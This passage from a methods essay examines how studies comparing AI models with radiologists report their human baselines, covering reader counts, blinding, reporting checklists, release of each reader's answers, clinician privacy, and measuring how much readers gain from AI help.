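Measurement theory distinguishes validity, which is whether a score measures the skill a claim is about, from reliability, which is whether the score would be similar if someone repeated the study. If a paper uses residents to represent specialists, recruiting more residents won't make the comparison valid. A baseline from three specialists may be valid but unreliable.

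Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

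### Radiology studies before and after a checklist

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. In 109 of them, researchers tested models on radiology cases, and in about half of those they gave the models images. Only 29 of the 109 included a comparison with human readers, with a median of 3 readers and a range of 1 to 63.

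Only 11 of the 29 studies mentioned blinding. A clinician who has seen a model's answers may copy them or avoid the same mistakes, and either would change the gap between the clinician's score and the model's.

Forty-nine of the case-based studies had three or more participants to compare, counting both models and people. Only 11 of these corrected their p-values for the number of comparisons, as the chest device study did.

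Two checklists for this kind of research came out during the period, TRIPOD-LLM in July 2024 and MI-CLEAR-LLM that September. Suh and colleagues compared studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM. The only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was a fall in the share of studies that gave their full prompts, from 51.6% to 30.3%.

This is weak evidence that checklists don't work. Most papers published in the five months after July 2024 were probably finished before the checklist appeared, a limitation Suh and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the counts are also small. Blinding went from 5 of 10 human comparisons to 6 of 19, and a rough 95% interval for that change runs from a drop of 56 percentage points to a rise of 19.

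Suh and colleagues looked mostly for details about the model, such as its version and settings. They also recorded the number of human readers and whether the paper mentioned blinding, but not the readers' qualifications, how the researchers recruited them or whether their individual results were available. A study could do well on nearly all of these elements and still report only one average for unspecified "radiologists".

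### The errors that good reporting prevents

A human baseline needs a defined population of experts and an explanation of how the researchers recruited from it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for a description of the human sample and its recruitment in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI. They cite Wei and colleagues on reports that claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Without this information, readers may mistake a result about residents, or about volunteers who enjoy difficult quizzes, for one about specialists.

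The description should include whom the researchers excluded and why. Kang and colleagues kept only participants who failed at most two of eight attention checks. If researchers set such a rule in advance, they can't dismiss a weak reader as careless after seeing the scores. In the chest X-ray audit, excluding L.A. would have raised the average by 6 points.

Researchers should also justify the number of readers before they start. This shows how precise the baseline will be and prevents them from recruiting until they like the result. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the average radiologist, so it has a 50% chance of beating the average of three. If the researchers add a fourth reader only when the model loses, its chance of beating the reported average rises to 58%.

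The people and the model should get the same inputs and instructions, or the paper should list the differences. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report those differences and how they elicited the human performance. Human scores vary widely on V*, a benchmark about details in high-resolution images. The published score is 98.95%, but people scored at most 60.6% when Kang and colleagues gave them 96 of its questions on a screen without zoom. Each question had two options, so guessing would get 50%. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points below the published baseline and 19 points above the one without zoom.

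To test whether a model could match ordinary practice, researchers need to give clinicians their usual tools, even if that means the clinicians and the model work under different conditions. Readers can tell which comparison was made only if the paper describes both setups, including the model's full prompt.

A paper should also state whether each interval covers new cases, new readers or both, because an interval that covers only new cases doesn't show the range of scores other doctors would get.

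### What can be recalculated from published answers

The most useful thing a study can release is each reader's answer to each case. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) recommend this for text labels, preferably with the labelers kept anonymous, so that users of the data can decide how to combine the answers. In one dataset they analyzed, 82 people had marked which emotions a text expressed. For disgust, 27 of them had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Doctors probably agree more about X-rays than people do about disgust, but publishing only the majority answer would hide doctors' disagreements too.

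The table shows what other researchers can calculate from each level of detail.

| What the study publishes | Leave-one-out averages | Majority answer | McNemar's test against one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader average only | no | no | no |
| Each reader's overall score | yes | no | no |
| Number of votes for each answer, by case | no | yes | no |
| Each reader's answer to each case | yes | yes | yes |

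McNemar's test also requires the model's answer to each case. Researchers can release a file that lists answers by question number, without the questions or images, even if the test is private.

### When specialists cost too much

The usual defense of a small study is that specialists are expensive, so a larger one may not be feasible. *DobicVLM* (2026), which describes a model that writes chest X-ray reports, gives the cost of board-certified radiologists as a reason for its small sample and cites the 50 cases in Radiology's Last Exam as a precedent. The cost is a real constraint, but having a precedent doesn't make the results from a small sample more precise.

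A study with a limited human baseline, or none, does better to claim less. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of 32 difficult patient cases, reports that it has no physician comparison yet and that one is planned. It also warns against reading its failure rates as everyday error rates. McCaslin and colleagues ask studies that can't feasibly include a human baseline to explain why and to provide some other point of comparison. A study with three radiologists can limit the claim in its title and abstract to those three.

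Researchers can also get a more precise average from the same number of readings. In the earlier invented example, three radiologists each read the same 400 cases, and their average score had a standard error of 3.8 points. If 12 radiologists each read a different 100 of those cases, so that every case still gets three readings, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. But the researchers have to recruit four times as many radiologists, and individual scores are harder to compare because the readers saw different cases.

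Researchers needed each clinician's answers to calculate the average. Since they already have this data, cost is a poor reason to withhold it.

### When clinicians can be identified

Privacy is a more serious objection to releasing those answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports results under the readers' initials, and the readers are co-authors, so anyone can look up who missed the most findings. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* names its two readers by initials but labels their scores Reader 1 and Reader 2. An outsider would have a 50% chance of guessing which reader is which, and each reader could probably recognize the other's scores.

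Clinicians have some reason to worry about how their individual results might be used. *How to Make Feedback More Effective?* describes interviews about performance reports for endoscopists. Some participants feared that doctors with poor results could lose their hospital privileges or raise concerns at the licensing body, while others were willing to share results with the public. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that calculating error rates for individual radiologists led to under-reporting of errors and very rarely identified a poor performer. Reporting increased after a switch to a nonpunitive system.

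Those programs measured daily work. A score on 80 deliberately difficult X-rays is poor evidence of how a radiologist performs at work, but an employer might not make that distinction. The threat of exposure could also bias the baseline. If the doctors who expect to do badly are the most likely to decline to take part, the remaining volunteers will score higher than doctors in general.

Coded identifiers solve much of this problem. If a study labels a clinician Reader A on every case, other researchers can do every calculation in the table without knowing the clinician's name. The code offers less protection if the paper also gives details that could identify the clinician, such as exactly ten years of experience in a panel of three. Reporting experience in broad ranges helps, as does recruiting readers who aren't co-authors.

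Removing every link between people and their answers protects them better, but it also means they can't withdraw their answers later. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced labels, includes an example of such a dataset. Researchers who keep the names and codes in a separate, restricted file can remove someone's data on request, although they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

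Another option is to share the answers only on request, as Yu and colleagues did with the data on radiologists working with and without AI. This makes checking slower than an open download would, but the researchers know who has the data and could ask users to agree not to identify anyone.

### Measuring people who work with AI

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to testing AI alone against people alone. They argue that such tests encourage developers to replace workers, and that they neglect abilities that matter in a team, such as asking good questions and expressing uncertainty. They would instead measure how much better people do with AI than without it. They would keep standalone tests as a cheap first screen, follow them with tests using simulated users, and reserve studies with real participants for systems close to deployment.

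Research in radiology gives some support for this approach. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Eleven compared AI alone with human readers, six compared readers with and without AI, and four did both. Standalone systems did well on some tasks and worse on others, while AI help improved readers' performance more consistently. Only three of the studies tested generative models, the group that includes VLMs, and none of the studies measured patient outcomes.

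Measuring the gain from AI can greatly reduce the effect of differences between readers, because each reader is compared with their own unaided score. Suppose three radiologists score 69, 75 and 81 alone, and 74, 79 and 87 with AI. The 95% interval for their average unaided score is ±15 points, but their gains are 5, 4 and 6 points, so the interval for the average gain is only ±2.5 points.

This works only if readers gain similar amounts, but Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found that less experienced readers tended to gain more. For example, if trainees gain 10 points and specialists gain 2, a panel of six trainees and two specialists will gain 8 points on average, while a panel of two trainees and six specialists will gain 4. So the choice of readers would still affect the result. Panels would probably still be small, too. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology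 assessment of cancer*, a review of studies in which readers used AI, the median number of readers per dataset was 5.5, with a range of 2 to 18.

Errors in the answer key and an unusual mix of cases would still matter. In team tests, readers also differ in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this a particularly important confounder and want researchers to develop ways to measure it. They also warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the diversity of real people. A panel of simulated radiologists could therefore look much more uniform than a real one, which would make the result seem more certain than it is.

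Some decisions will still require a direct comparison between AI and clinicians. For example, a hospital that wants AI to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist has to know how many abnormal X-rays the AI would miss and how many its radiologists miss now.
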